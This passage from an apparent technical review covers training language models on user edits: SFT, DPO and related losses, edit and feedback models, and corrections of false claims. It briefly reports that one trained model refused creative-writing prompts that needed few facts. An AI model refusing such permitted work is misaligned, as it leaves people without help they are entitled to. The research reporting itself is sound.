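The tap example shows what the reference model does. If it writes "bathroom" 60% of the time and "kitchen" 20%, the two kinds of pair occur with probabilities 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. "Kitchen" therefore wins by 27 to 1 in the log, although users favour it by only 9 to 1, because the model supplied three times as many "bathroom" drafts. DPO measures its changes from the reference model, which writes "kitchen" only a third as often as "bathroom". Multiplying 27 by one third gives the correct odds of 9 to 1. (This sets the β inside DPO to 1, as Misra and colleagues do in their analysis.)

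Misra and colleagues give one example of an editor who satisfies the equation. This editor produces the best output with a certain probability and each of the others with a lower one, whatever the draft was. An editor whose output doesn't depend on the draft is writing from scratch, so the example does little to show that ordinary editors would satisfy it. The equation also holds for this editor at only one value of β, which the editor's behavior determines. In practice, developers choose β by trying a few values.

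#### An editor who finds deleting easier

Deleting a sentence takes much less effort than writing one. Suppose the model drafts two versions of the message to the landlord equally often, and the long version adds "It has been dripping since Monday." Most users would choose the long version if they saw both. But in 10% of the long drafts the day is wrong, and users delete the sentence instead of checking the date. When the sentence is missing, only 2% of users add it.

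These users turn long messages into short ones five times as often as the reverse, so by the balance equation, the ideal model should write the short version five times as often as the long one. But "ideal" here means needing few edits, and users leave the short version alone more often even though they like it less, because improving it takes work. Testing whether the equation holds wouldn't reveal this problem, since it holds exactly for these users if β is about 0.3.

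All three objectives push the model towards short messages, but not equally:

- With SFT, the model writes the long version 46% of the time, down from 50%, because most long drafts survive unedited and become targets.
- With DPO and a β of 1, the share falls to 17%, because DPO ignores the unedited drafts and sees only the five-to-one ratio among the edits. At a β of 0.1, the long version would almost disappear.
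- A cost model would predict an average of 0.6 words of editing for the long version and 0.12 for the short one, so reinforcement learning would also favour the short one.

If the users only ever deleted text, the equation could not hold. It would require the ideal model to give the long version a probability of zero, and a finite editing cost can't lower a probability that far.

### What each method needs from the data

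Misra and colleagues also assume that users turn any draft into the best output with probability at least γ. γ is high for an editor who usually fixes everything and low for one who fixes a single thing and stops. They prove a theorem about each objective.

For SFT, the result depends on γ and on how far the original model is from the ideal one. Suppose 60% of the original model's probability would have to move to other outputs to match the ideal model. One round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of that difference, so the edited outputs differ from the ideal by at most 30% if γ is 0.5, and at most 54% if γ is 0.1. SFT learns to imitate the edited outputs, so more data of the same kind can't remove the remaining difference.

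The theorem for DPO doesn't depend on how large γ is. If the balance equation holds, DPO can get as close to the ideal as the developer likes, given enough edits. The number of edits it needs depends on coverage, meaning how well the logged pairs test the model's scoring of the outputs it will favour after training. For example, if the log contains only emails and the model starts writing poems, the pairs won't show whether the poems are good.

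The guarantee for the cost objective depends on how often the original model already writes the outputs that the ideal model would favour, and on how complicated the cost function is. A cost that depends on a few simple features, such as length, takes far fewer examples to learn. The theorem doesn't need the balance equation, because the method never treats an edit as a preference. But the method still defines a good output as one that people edit little, so it wouldn't help with the users who delete.

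### Simulated users who fix everything or only some things

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues adapted the summary and email tasks that Gao and colleagues had used to test CIPHER. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played both a strong user and a weak user. The strong user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on a list, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The weak user edited for only some of the preferences, picked at random. Both would be happy with the same final text, but the weak user's edits leave the draft further from it.

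The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested two ways of combining them. Early ensembling trains one model on the sum of the DPO and SFT objectives. Late ensembling keeps the SFT, DPO and early-ensemble models, and for each new request it usually uses the one whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, while occasionally trying the others.

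All the models then wrote 200 texts for the strong user, whichever user had supplied the training data. The table shows the average number of word changes per word of draft, so lower is better. The columns give the task and the user who supplied the training data.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
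| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT nearly halved the amount of editing that summaries needed when it used the strong user's edits, but barely reduced it with the weak user's, as the theory predicts. If a summary should be brief and in bullet points, a weak user might shorten it but leave it as a paragraph, and SFT then uses the short paragraph as the target. Another edit might add the bullet points but leave the summary too long. With DPO, which compares each original with its edited version, the model can learn from the first edit to prefer shorter summaries and from the second to prefer bullet points, and then do both.

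However, the evidence for DPO's advantage with weak users is limited. SFT's score of 0.93 varied a lot between training runs. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time, SFT and DPO scored almost the same on those summaries (0.77 and 0.78). DPO also beat SFT on emails with both kinds of user, so the user's strength isn't the only factor.

#### Why DPO made some summaries worse

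With the strong user's summaries, DPO raised the cost from 0.95 to 1.08, so users had to make more changes than the draft had words. For the other test user, the cost rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Misra and colleagues don't explain these increases directly, but they report that the DPO and early-ensemble models tended to repeat text until they ran out of space. The researchers cut off each output where the repetition began.

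A likely explanation is that DPO rewards only the gap in probability between the two outputs. A strong user may turn a plain paragraph into questions and answers, which the original model would hardly ever write. DPO can widen the gap by making the paragraph much less probable, without making the questions and answers probable enough for the model to write them. The lost probability then goes to other outputs, including repetitive ones.

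The early ensemble's result supports this explanation. Adding the SFT objective, which directly raises the probability of the edited output, reduced the cost from 1.08 to 0.21. But on emails from the weak user, the early ensemble did worse than either SFT or DPO alone. Misra and colleagues suspect they gave the SFT objective the wrong weight, because they chose the weight by how well the model predicted held-out edits rather than by how much editing its drafts needed.

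They prefer late ensembling because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but the margin was tiny (0.159 against 0.161 for the early ensemble). Late ensembling also has to try the worse models to find the best one, and the user has to edit the drafts those models produce.

The experiments didn't include the cost objective because it was too hard to implement. The simulated users also had no reason to avoid effort, and they changed style more than facts. The results therefore show how incomplete edits affect SFT and DPO, but not what happens when people delete text they could have fixed.

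### Post-edited translations

Berger and colleagues had found a similar benefit from combining the two objectives in 2024, using human edits. They trained a translation model, Tower-Base, on 7,000 corrected translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. They compared SFT with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs instead of always rewarding a larger one. They also tried adding the two objectives together and, separately, running SFT before preference training.

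SFT on the corrected translations also raised the probability of the uncorrected machine translations, which the model had not been trained on. As the token-level argument explains, the two versions share most of their words, so raising the probability of every word in one also raises the probability of much of the other, including its mistakes.

Berger and colleagues then measured how often the model gave the corrected translation a higher probability than the uncorrected one. The table gives the percentages for test sentences that people had edited.

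| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 59% |
| SFT | 62% | 57% |
| IPO | 68% | 62% |
| SFT, then both objectives together | 69% | 68% |

The last method also produced the best translations overall. On a 100-point automatic quality score, it beat SFT alone by 0.3 points for German and 0.6 for Russian. These gains are small, and no human readers checked them.

IPO alone did well in German but badly in Russian, where its translations scored 5.6 points lower than those of SFT. Before training, the model often translated the instruction into Russian instead of the text it was given. Preference training could teach it to rank a corrected translation above an uncorrected one, but it still had to learn to translate the text. A developer whose model can't yet do the task should therefore start with SFT.

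SFT may add little to a model that is already competent. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, the improvement came from the preference training, and the best preference objective depended on the data. On a validation set, DPO did best with pairs of separate answers, while a variant suited to closely matched pairs did best with the revisions.

### Learning from repeated small improvements

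The limit on SFT with weak editors applies to a single round of training on old drafts. Improvements can accumulate if the developer trains on the edits, has people edit the new model's drafts and trains again. In the earlier example, an editor with a γ of 0.1 reduces a difference of 60% to at most 54% in one round, but to about 21% after ten. Misra and colleagues analyse a similar procedure but don't test it.

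Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) tested a preference-based method in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. In coactive learning, the user's version has to be better than the draft but needn't be the best possible. α measures the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. In the earlier effort example, the draft had a quality of 2, the light edit 5 and the full rewrite 7. If the rewrite is the best possible answer, the light edit has an α of (5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.6.

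They prove that the model's average shortfall from the best answers is at most

(average error in the feedback + average loss of the preference learner) / α

Weak edits therefore slow learning without preventing it. The limit is six times as high when α is 0.1 as when it is 0.6, but it still falls as the preference learner improves, until only the errors in the feedback remain.

Their algorithm, CoRLL, has the current model write a draft, pairs it with the user's better version, updates the model with DPO and repeats. A stronger model stood in for the user. In the main tests, it wrote several answers and returned one that was better than the draft, but not necessarily the best. For comparison, the researchers also used DPO to train a model on pairs of its own outputs, using the same stronger model's scores to choose the preferred output in each pair.

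On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred CoRLL's output to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained on pairs of its own outputs. Part of the advantage probably comes from using a stronger model to write the winning texts, as with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions described earlier. The stronger model wrote each answer from scratch in these tests instead of editing one. In separate tests closer to editing, it rewrote only the last five or ten tokens of each summary, and the trained model still improved.

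CoRLL also worked well with wrong feedback. Its score on the Reddit summaries stayed at 67% when the "better" version was worse in up to about 35% of the pairs. But these errors arose when the stronger model couldn't beat the draft and returned its best attempt anyway, so the two versions in many of the wrong pairs were probably similar in quality. There was also no reason for the errors to favour any particular kind of text. When users delete useful sentences because it is quicker than correcting them, their errors all favour shorter text, and collecting more of their edits would only strengthen the model's bias towards short messages.

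## Copying, rewriting and other habits learned from edits

People who edit for their own use tend to save themselves work, and a model trained on their edits can pick up the habit. A developer can limit this by having one person decide what is wrong with a draft and another fix it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia divided the work this way in *HelpSteer3* to collect data for a feedback model, which comments on a draft, and an edit model, which revises the draft to address the comments.

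### One group comments and another edits

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from collections of real conversations with ChatGPT and had more than a dozen other models write the drafts. The annotators, over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries, could look up facts online but couldn't use language models.

Three to five people commented on each draft, and each comment began by rating the draft as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The researchers kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most closely, because the outliers they had inspected tended to be mistaken. A separate group of annotators then edited the draft to follow the comments.

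Editors never saw drafts that most commenters had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful at all, since the first kind had nothing to improve and the second needed rewriting from scratch. This was a sensible use of editors' time, but an edit model trained on the resulting data gets no examples in which the right response is to change nothing or to start again.

Each editor also wrote a summary of the changes. The researchers used a language model to check which comments each summary covered, then removed the others so that the edit model wouldn't learn to ignore comments. The final data contain 14,461 edited drafts with an average of 2.3 comments each.

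### Edits that ignored the comments

Early in the project, many editors changed what they personally thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues called these bad edits and had the tasks redone. When they inspected samples in which an editor disagreed with the commenters, the commenters were right much more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that incentives explain this, because an editor who notices a serious fault has to fix it, while a commenter only has to mention it.

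In 3,274 drafts that had both good and bad edits, the bad edits shortened the draft by an average of 122 characters, or 7%, and the good edits lengthened it by 32. Deleting text is easier than writing it, as when users cut a sentence rather than check the date. But the change in length varied so much between edits (the standard deviation was 804 characters for the bad ones) that a bad edit can't be identified by length alone.

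The paper's example of a bad edit is longer than the draft. The draft explains "tourism marriage" in eight numbered points, and one commenter found the point about unique experiences too generic. The good edit deletes that point and changes nothing else. The bad edit also deletes it, but drops a point about the local economy, adds a sentence about vendors' prices, and ends with a new paragraph on marrying legally at home before a symbolic ceremony abroad. That paragraph is sensible advice, and some readers would probably prefer the bad edit. It counts as bad because the editor departed from the comments, which doesn't always make the answer worse.

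### Why the edit model copied

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the good edits, giving it the prompt, the draft and the comments as input. The model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments identified clear faults. No human editor in the data had done this.

They attribute this to SFT's token-by-token loss, since most tokens in an edited answer come straight from the draft. As the previous section showed, retained words can receive far more training signal than changed ones. The effect should be stronger for an edit model, because the draft is part of its input and copying is an easy way to predict the retained words.

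This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also heavily penalizes a model that gives the changed words a low probability, and every draft in the training data had some changes. How the model chooses words probably matters too. In their tests, Wang and colleagues had the edit model pick the most probable token at every step.

Suppose a reviewer comments that an answer is vague, and an editor might start improving it at any of 20 sentences. The model might give a 95% probability to copying each sentence and 5% to changing it. If it always picks the more likely option, it copies every sentence and returns the draft unchanged. If it sampled from the same probabilities instead, it would leave only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of such drafts unchanged. To avoid the problem, the model would have to track whether it had changed anything yet and, if it hadn't, become more likely to edit as it neared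 the end of the draft.

Copying is easy to miss in evaluation because an unchanged draft usually looks fine. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) describes models that write edits as scripts of operations such as insertions and deletions. With one source of training data, 96.93% of a model's edits were valid, but 90.40% of its outputs were identical to the input. Mixing in random edits gave the highest share of valid edits that changed something, about 51%.

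*HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem in both training and evaluation. It adds a second loss, averaged over only the changed tokens, to the usual one. If 10 of 200 tokens have changed and the usual loss is an average over all 200, each changed token counts 21 times as much as a retained one, and the 10 together count slightly more than the other 190. The evaluation includes accuracy on the changed passages alone. The system also generates some of the model's weights separately for each request, so its overall scores don't isolate the benefit of the extra loss.

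### Training against copies and bad edits

Wang and colleagues kept the usual loss and added reinforcement learning. They first trained a reward model to score a good edit above a bad edit in half of the training pairs, and above the unchanged draft in the other half.

The edit model then wrote four versions of each edit, and training compared each version's score with the average of the other three. Suppose three versions make changes and score 2, while the fourth is a copy and scores 0. The copy is 2 points below the average of the others, and each changed version is two thirds of a point above. These differences add up to zero, so, unlike in SFT, the updates for any opening words that all four versions share cancel exactly. The remaining updates make a change more likely, and copying less likely, at the places where the versions differ.

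After this training, the model no longer returned drafts unchanged. The table shows how the full system and several variants improved drafts by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, Nvidia's version of a Llama model, on three tests judged by language models. AlpacaEval has simple prompts, MT Bench has harder ones, and Arena Hard has the most difficult, many of them about code.

| System | MT Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena Hard (%) | Mean length (characters) |
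|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts without editing | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 9.16 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 2,614 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 9.12 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 2,284 |
| Edit model trained without comments or reinforcement learning | 9.14 | 67.4 | 84.5 | 2,534 |
| Trained feedback model, with Nemotron as editor | 8.94 | 66.2 | 85.4 | 2,321 |
| Nemotron in both roles | 9.11 | 64.6 | 84.6 | 3,587 |

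Removing the copying habit barely affected the scores. The Arena Hard results have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the 0.6 points from reinforcement learning could be chance, and even the full system's lead over the unedited drafts isn't certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that comments don't help with simple prompts but matter for hard ones. The claim about hard prompts rests on a 1.9-point gap on Arena Hard between SFT models trained with and without comments, and the margins of error for those two scores also overlap.

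The benefit is much clearer for a weaker writer. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the drafts, editing raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8. The score on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, rose only from 35.0 to 36.9, within the margin of error. The edited answers were 29% longer, so the judge's preference for longer answers may explain part of the Arena Hard gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because using Nemotron in both roles produced the longest answers in the table without improving on the drafts' Arena Hard score.

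### How the edits changed length

Human editors lengthened the 14,461 drafts by 170 characters on average, but nearly all of the growth was in answers about code.

| Type of draft | Share of edits | Mean length before | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 33.5% | 1,715 | +34 |
| Science and technology | 8.3% | 1,609 | −28 |
| Code | 24.5% | 2,244 | +782 |
| Languages other than English | 33.7% | 1,141 | −91 |

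Without the code answers, the average edit would have shortened the draft by about 28 characters. Wang and colleagues think the editors of code added comments, explanations and support for more situations, such as running on Windows as well as Unix. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they encouraged commenters to consider whether the code had enough comments. Training on all of these edits could therefore produce a model that writes longer code because of one line in the instructions.

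Reinforcement learning lengthened the edited answers further, from an average of 2,284 characters to 2,614 on MT Bench. A rough calculation suggests that the end of copying explains little of this increase. Before reinforcement learning, editing added 85 characters on average. If 30% of answers were unchanged, the rest must have grown by about 121 characters each. Extending that growth to the unchanged answers would add only 36 characters to the average, but the actual increase was 330, so the edits themselves must have become longer. In the reward model's training pairs, the good edit was on average longer than both the bad edit and the unchanged draft, so the reward model may have learned to give longer answers higher scores.

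A model that never edits can also learn to write longer answers from training on edited ones. Wang and colleagues used their full system to edit eight drafts for each prompt, kept the best result, and fine-tuned other models on these answers. Llama 3.1 8B's Arena Hard score rose from 18.3 to 55.5, and its average answer grew from 1,320 characters to 3,380. Nemotron, a much larger model, wrote the original drafts, so this gain comes from imitating a stronger writer as well as from the editing.

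### Revisions built from marked passages

In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues described earlier, people marked the faulty passages and the model being trained rewrote them. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to invent demanding tasks based on restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. In 277 answers by Llama 3.1 8B, annotators marked 145 passages they liked and 1,303 they disliked. They also ticked reasons, such as "It's too wordy", on a list the researchers had developed in a pilot study.

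Llama fixed one disliked passage at a time, which gave 1,303 steps. Each chain of revisions follows a single annotator's marks. Agreement between annotators on passages was negligible, so another annotator's marks would have produced a different chain.

Training on every step ranked first in the researchers' ratings, as the earlier table showed. The next table gives each method's distance from first place in Elo points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The human ratings are based on 263 comparisons and GPT-4's automated ratings on 2,898.

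| Training data | Pairs | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −251 (−305 to −71) | −274 (−314 to −223) |
| Final versions only (SFT) | 0 | −257 (−310 to −70) | −276 (−313 to −234) |
| Two separate answers, ranked by a person | 277 | −169 (−247 to −4) | −253 (−291 to −207) |
| Original and first fix | 277 | −109 (−183 to +52) | −194 (−232 to −147) |
| Original and final version | 277 | −22 (−155 to +52) | −12 (−57 to +31) |
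| A sample of the steps | 277 | −14 (−120 to +105) | −27 (−76 to +28) |
| Every step | 1,303 | 0 | 0 |

If a method's interval includes zero, the method might be as good as the best one. According to the human judges, this is true of every method that trains on pairs of revisions, even the one that uses only the first fix. Only ordinary ranking, SFT and the original model are clearly behind, and the interval for ordinary ranking barely excludes zero. The automated judge also put the first-fix method clearly behind. Neither the human judges nor the automated judge found a reliable difference between full rewrites and stepwise edits.

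CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking passages, which took little extra time, produces about ten training pairs for every one from a ranking. They warn against simply counting pairs, and their results with sampled steps support the warning, since 1,303 steps did only slightly better than 277.

It is less obvious why the sampled steps did so much better than the same number of first fixes, since both kinds of pair contain a single correction. The first fix always deals with the first fault in the answer, so a model trained on first fixes learns little about later faults, while the sample covers the whole answer. In many of the sampled pairs, earlier steps had also improved the text around the correction, so the winning outputs were better overall.

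### When DPO lowers the probability of both outputs

CH-Wang and colleagues report that training on the stepwise edits with DPO could fail catastrophically. One probable cause is that DPO tends to make both outputs in a pair less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both outputs also falls on test data.

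Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even when both answers are single words. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single question to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, while variants of "Yes" became more likely.

A language model picks its next word by scoring each word in its vocabulary. It represents the text so far as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and has another vector for each word. A word's score is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first number in each word's vector measures how negative the word is and the second measures how neutral its tone is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2).

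Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal vector in the direction of the difference between them, (0, 2). The two words are equally negative, so negativity cancels out and only the neutral tone remains. A small step of (0, 1) has these effects:

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +1 | 60% | 42% |
| Never | −1 | 10% | 1% |
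| Yes | +2 | 30% | 57% |

DPO's objective has improved, because "No" is now 44 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, but the model has become more likely to give the opposite answer. Similarly, "kitchen" and "bathroom" are both rooms, so the difference between their vectors may contain little that marks a word as a room.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. Let H' be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions in the preferred output, and H the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

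⟨H', H⟩ − ‖H'‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of H'. In tests on two large preference datasets, pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the preferred output's probability. Edit distance did not predict the falls. Those datasets contain mostly separate answers, however, so the result doesn't show that a one-word edit is safe.

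The score suggests that DPO may be riskiest on edits that shorten a draft. If every position had the same internal vector, the score would be proportional to n' × (n − n'), where n' and n are the lengths of the preferred and rejected outputs. Cutting a draft from 120 words to 100 would give 100 × 20 = 2,000, while expanding one from 100 words to 120 would give 120 × (−20) = −2,400. Real vectors differ from position to position, but Razin and colleagues found that the rejected output was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs.

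Displacement matters most when both outputs are acceptable for the same reason. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores led to an even higher refusal rate.

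#### Runaway answers after small edits

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, observed that models they trained for conversations with autistic children tended to agree with a child's mistakes, which can reinforce them. They used GPT-4.1 to make minimal edits to the models' replies, creating 912 training pairs, each with one reply that agreed with the mistake and one that didn't.

GPT-4.1 judged that a Qwen model trained with plain DPO avoided agreeing with mistakes in 87% of test cases, up from 58% after SFT. But its average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 17.8, and the share of repeated four-token phrases rose from 1% to 4%. The researchers traced this to the special token that ends a reply, which had become much less likely at the point where a good reply should stop.

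### Losses designed for closely matched pairs

The remedies either change how much each token counts or control which way the two probabilities move.

Lai and colleagues gave less weight to the words in the rejected reply that also appear in the preferred one, and more weight to the others. The model then avoided agreeing more often, in 92% of cases, and its average reply fell to 7.8 tokens. Giving the shared words no weight did worse, perhaps because they help keep the rest of the reply stable. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes a more selective version, which reduces the penalty on rejected tokens only where the penalty would interfere with the preferred output.

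*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers structured records in which the right and wrong versions may differ by a single label. The method adds an SFT-style term for preferred tokens the model is unsure of, so DPO can't make those tokens less likely while improving its overall margin. It raised scores for labels and links between records by 12% relative to SFT.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead control the direction of movement. Let r(y) be β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is positive if training has made an output more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. DPO depends only on r(y') − r(y). Their two losses also depend on the individual values:

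- APO-zero minimizes −σ(r(y')) + σ(r(y)), which pushes the edited output up and the draft down.
- APO-down minimizes σ(r(y')) − σ(r(y') − r(y)), which pushes both down, the draft further than the edited output.

The table compares two results of training with the same gap between the outputs. Lower losses are better.

| Result of training | r(y') | r(y) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
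| No change | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited output rises, draft falls | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both fall | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO gives both results the same loss. APO-zero is better for the first and APO-down for the second. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred outputs are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse.

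Their own experiment fits this rule. APO-zero worked best on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of Llama's answers, while APO-down lowered the average score on the June questions by 5.2 points. The loss also strongly affected answer length. Answers on AlpacaEval grew by 520 characters with APO-zero, 966 with DPO and 2,559 with APO-down, although the training pairs were the same. With SFT they grew by 6,108, which suggests that some answers failed to stop.

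CH-Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Of the four losses they tried, APO-down did best on their revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule would imply that the model was already writing better answers than the revisions. This is conceivable for the intermediate steps, which still contain passages that the annotator disliked, but not for the final versions, since fine-tuning on those had not changed the model's rating. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but a developer with closely matched pairs should test several losses.

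### Light edits or heavy ones

The size of an edit seems to matter less than one might expect. CH-Wang and colleagues compared complete rewrites with single corrections taken from all parts of the answer, using 277 pairs for each, and found no reliable difference. But a complete rewrite also fixes more faults than a single correction, so their comparison can't separate the effect of an edit's size from the effect of how much it improves the answer.

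Lai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of edit size. They created a second set of pairs that targeted the same kind of fault, but didn't ask GPT-4.1 to keep its changes small. Models trained on the minimal edits did better with all five losses tested, but only by 2 to 8 of the 182 test cases. The replies were only about 15 characters long, so even the minimal edits changed a good deal of each reply.

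Length could still explain some of the results. CH-Wang and colleagues told Llama to keep each revision close to the original length, but in their printed example, a point about nacho toppings roughly doubled in length. Wang and colleagues' edited answers were longer than the drafts in every test, and only AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

Automated judges are another concern. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, human judges rated the model trained on ordinary rankings 82 points above the original, while the automated judge rated it only 21 points above. Using only the automated judge would have made the revisions look even better compared with the ordinary rankings. Wang and colleagues had people compare 44 pairs of answers, each with one answer from Nemotron alone and one from a larger version of the editing system that also chose among several drafts. The edited answer was better in 16 cases,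 worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

All the revision experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the HelpSteer3 results show that size can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues trained feedback and edit models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same data, without reinforcement learning. Edits from the 8-billion-parameter models lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on all three tests, with its Arena Hard score falling from 18.3 to 15.8. Edits from the 70-billion-parameter models raised its Arena Hard score to 34.0.

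## Correcting false and harmful answers

Two editors can agree on what is wrong with an answer and still correct it in ways that teach a model different habits. Suppose a parent asks a model, "My eight-month-old has a cough. What can I give her?" and it replies, "Offer her milk often. A spoonful of honey will soothe the cough, and honey is safe from six months." The first sentence is good advice, but the second is dangerous. Honey can ease a cough in older children, but in babies under one it can cause botulism, a rare and serious illness.

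| Correction | Edited answer | Rule a model could learn from many such edits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | "Offer her milk often." | Keep answers short and make few specific claims |
| Replace it with the right fact | "Offer her milk often. Don't give her honey before her first birthday, because it can cause botulism." | State the specific fact, whether or not the model knows it |
| Add uncertainty | "Offer her milk often. Honey might soothe the cough, but I'm not sure it's safe at her age." | Hedge medical claims, even well-established ones |
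| Decline to answer | "I can't give medical advice. Please ask a doctor." | Refuse questions that sound medical |

The replacement is clearly best for this parent because it is the only option that warns against honey. But the best edit for one answer may not be the best policy for a whole dataset, because a model that learns to state specific facts will also state them when it is wrong.

The training objective also affects what the model learns. SFT trains the model only on a brief reply about milk. DPO also uses the deleted sentence, but the two outputs differ only in whether the answer stops after "often" or goes on to recommend honey, so the model could learn that the honey advice was bad or that the answer was too long.

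The rules in the table are inferences from how training works. Experiments have tested parts of them, usually by comparing two or three of the policies.

### Replacing false claims

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators replaced false claims in answers about images from a model called Muffin, which might describe a chair that wasn't in the picture or misread a clock. They corrected about 1,400 answers, which had an average of 64 words after correction and 2.65 corrected passages. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

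Yu and colleagues trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that gives the changed words more weight. Where DPO uses the log-probability of an output, their version uses

(sum of log p over unchanged words + 5 × sum of log p over changed words) / N

Here N is the number of unchanged words plus five times the number of changed words. If 8 of 64 words are changed, they make up 42% of the total weight instead of 12.5%.

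Human annotators then looked for false claims in answers to 146 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one.

| Training | Any false claim | False objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Muffin) | 74.7 | 33.6 |
| Human-written answers to image questions | 65.1 | 34.3 |
| The same, plus corrections with equal weights | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| The same, plus corrections with changed words weighted by 5 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

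The paper's headline figure of 34.8% is the relative reduction in false objects. The rate of false claims of all types fell by 19.2 points, and half of that came from the extra training on image questions, before the model had seen any corrections. But the corrections seem to account for the whole reduction in false objects. Putting extra weight on changed words made a difference of only 2 points, or about three answers.

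Training on 200 corrections reduced false claims about as much as training on 2,000 ranked pairs. But the rankings came from another project, so the answers and annotators differed as well as the type of feedback. The gain in accuracy also came with lower scores on a separate test, where detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6, although conversation improved.

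The researchers reused the corrections to train LLaVA, another image model, but its rate of answers with false claims fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, probably because the corrections targeted Muffin's mistakes, which LLaVA may not have shared. In 2024, the researchers also applied the method to a stronger model, OmniLMM-12B. More recent experiments on false answers have mostly used language models to make the edits.

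#### When the model doesn't know the right fact

A model describing an image can use the image itself, but to answer the parent it has to recall that honey is dangerous to infants. Training a model to state facts it can't recall may teach it to guess.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on answers written by volunteers for an open dataset. They split each answer into claims and had a language model write five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3-4B, the model they were about to train, answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. 79% of the claims met this test.

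They then built three training sets with the same prompts but different proportions of known claims in the answers. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows how the trained models did when asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
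| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on known claims made the answers more accurate but less informative. It also led to far more refusals, even though all three training sets contained the same number of them. Becker and colleagues don't explain this, but when all the other answers contain only facts the model knows, a refusal reliably indicates that it lacks the knowledge. This connection is weaker when the other answers also contain unfamiliar facts.

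The experiment used one small model, and the number of claims per answer differed slightly across the sets. But the prompts and refusals were the same in every set, so the results are good evidence that a true correction can encourage false answers elsewhere.

The refusals also extended to prompts that didn't warrant them. In the main experiment, a model trained with the same filter refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts were creative-writing tasks, which need few facts.

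A developer could run the same check on the honey correction by asking the model several differently worded questions about whether babies under one can have honey. If it answers that they shouldn't, training on the replacement teaches it to use information it already has. If it doesn't, the developer may need to put the fact in a document in the prompt.

### Removing doubtful claims or marking them

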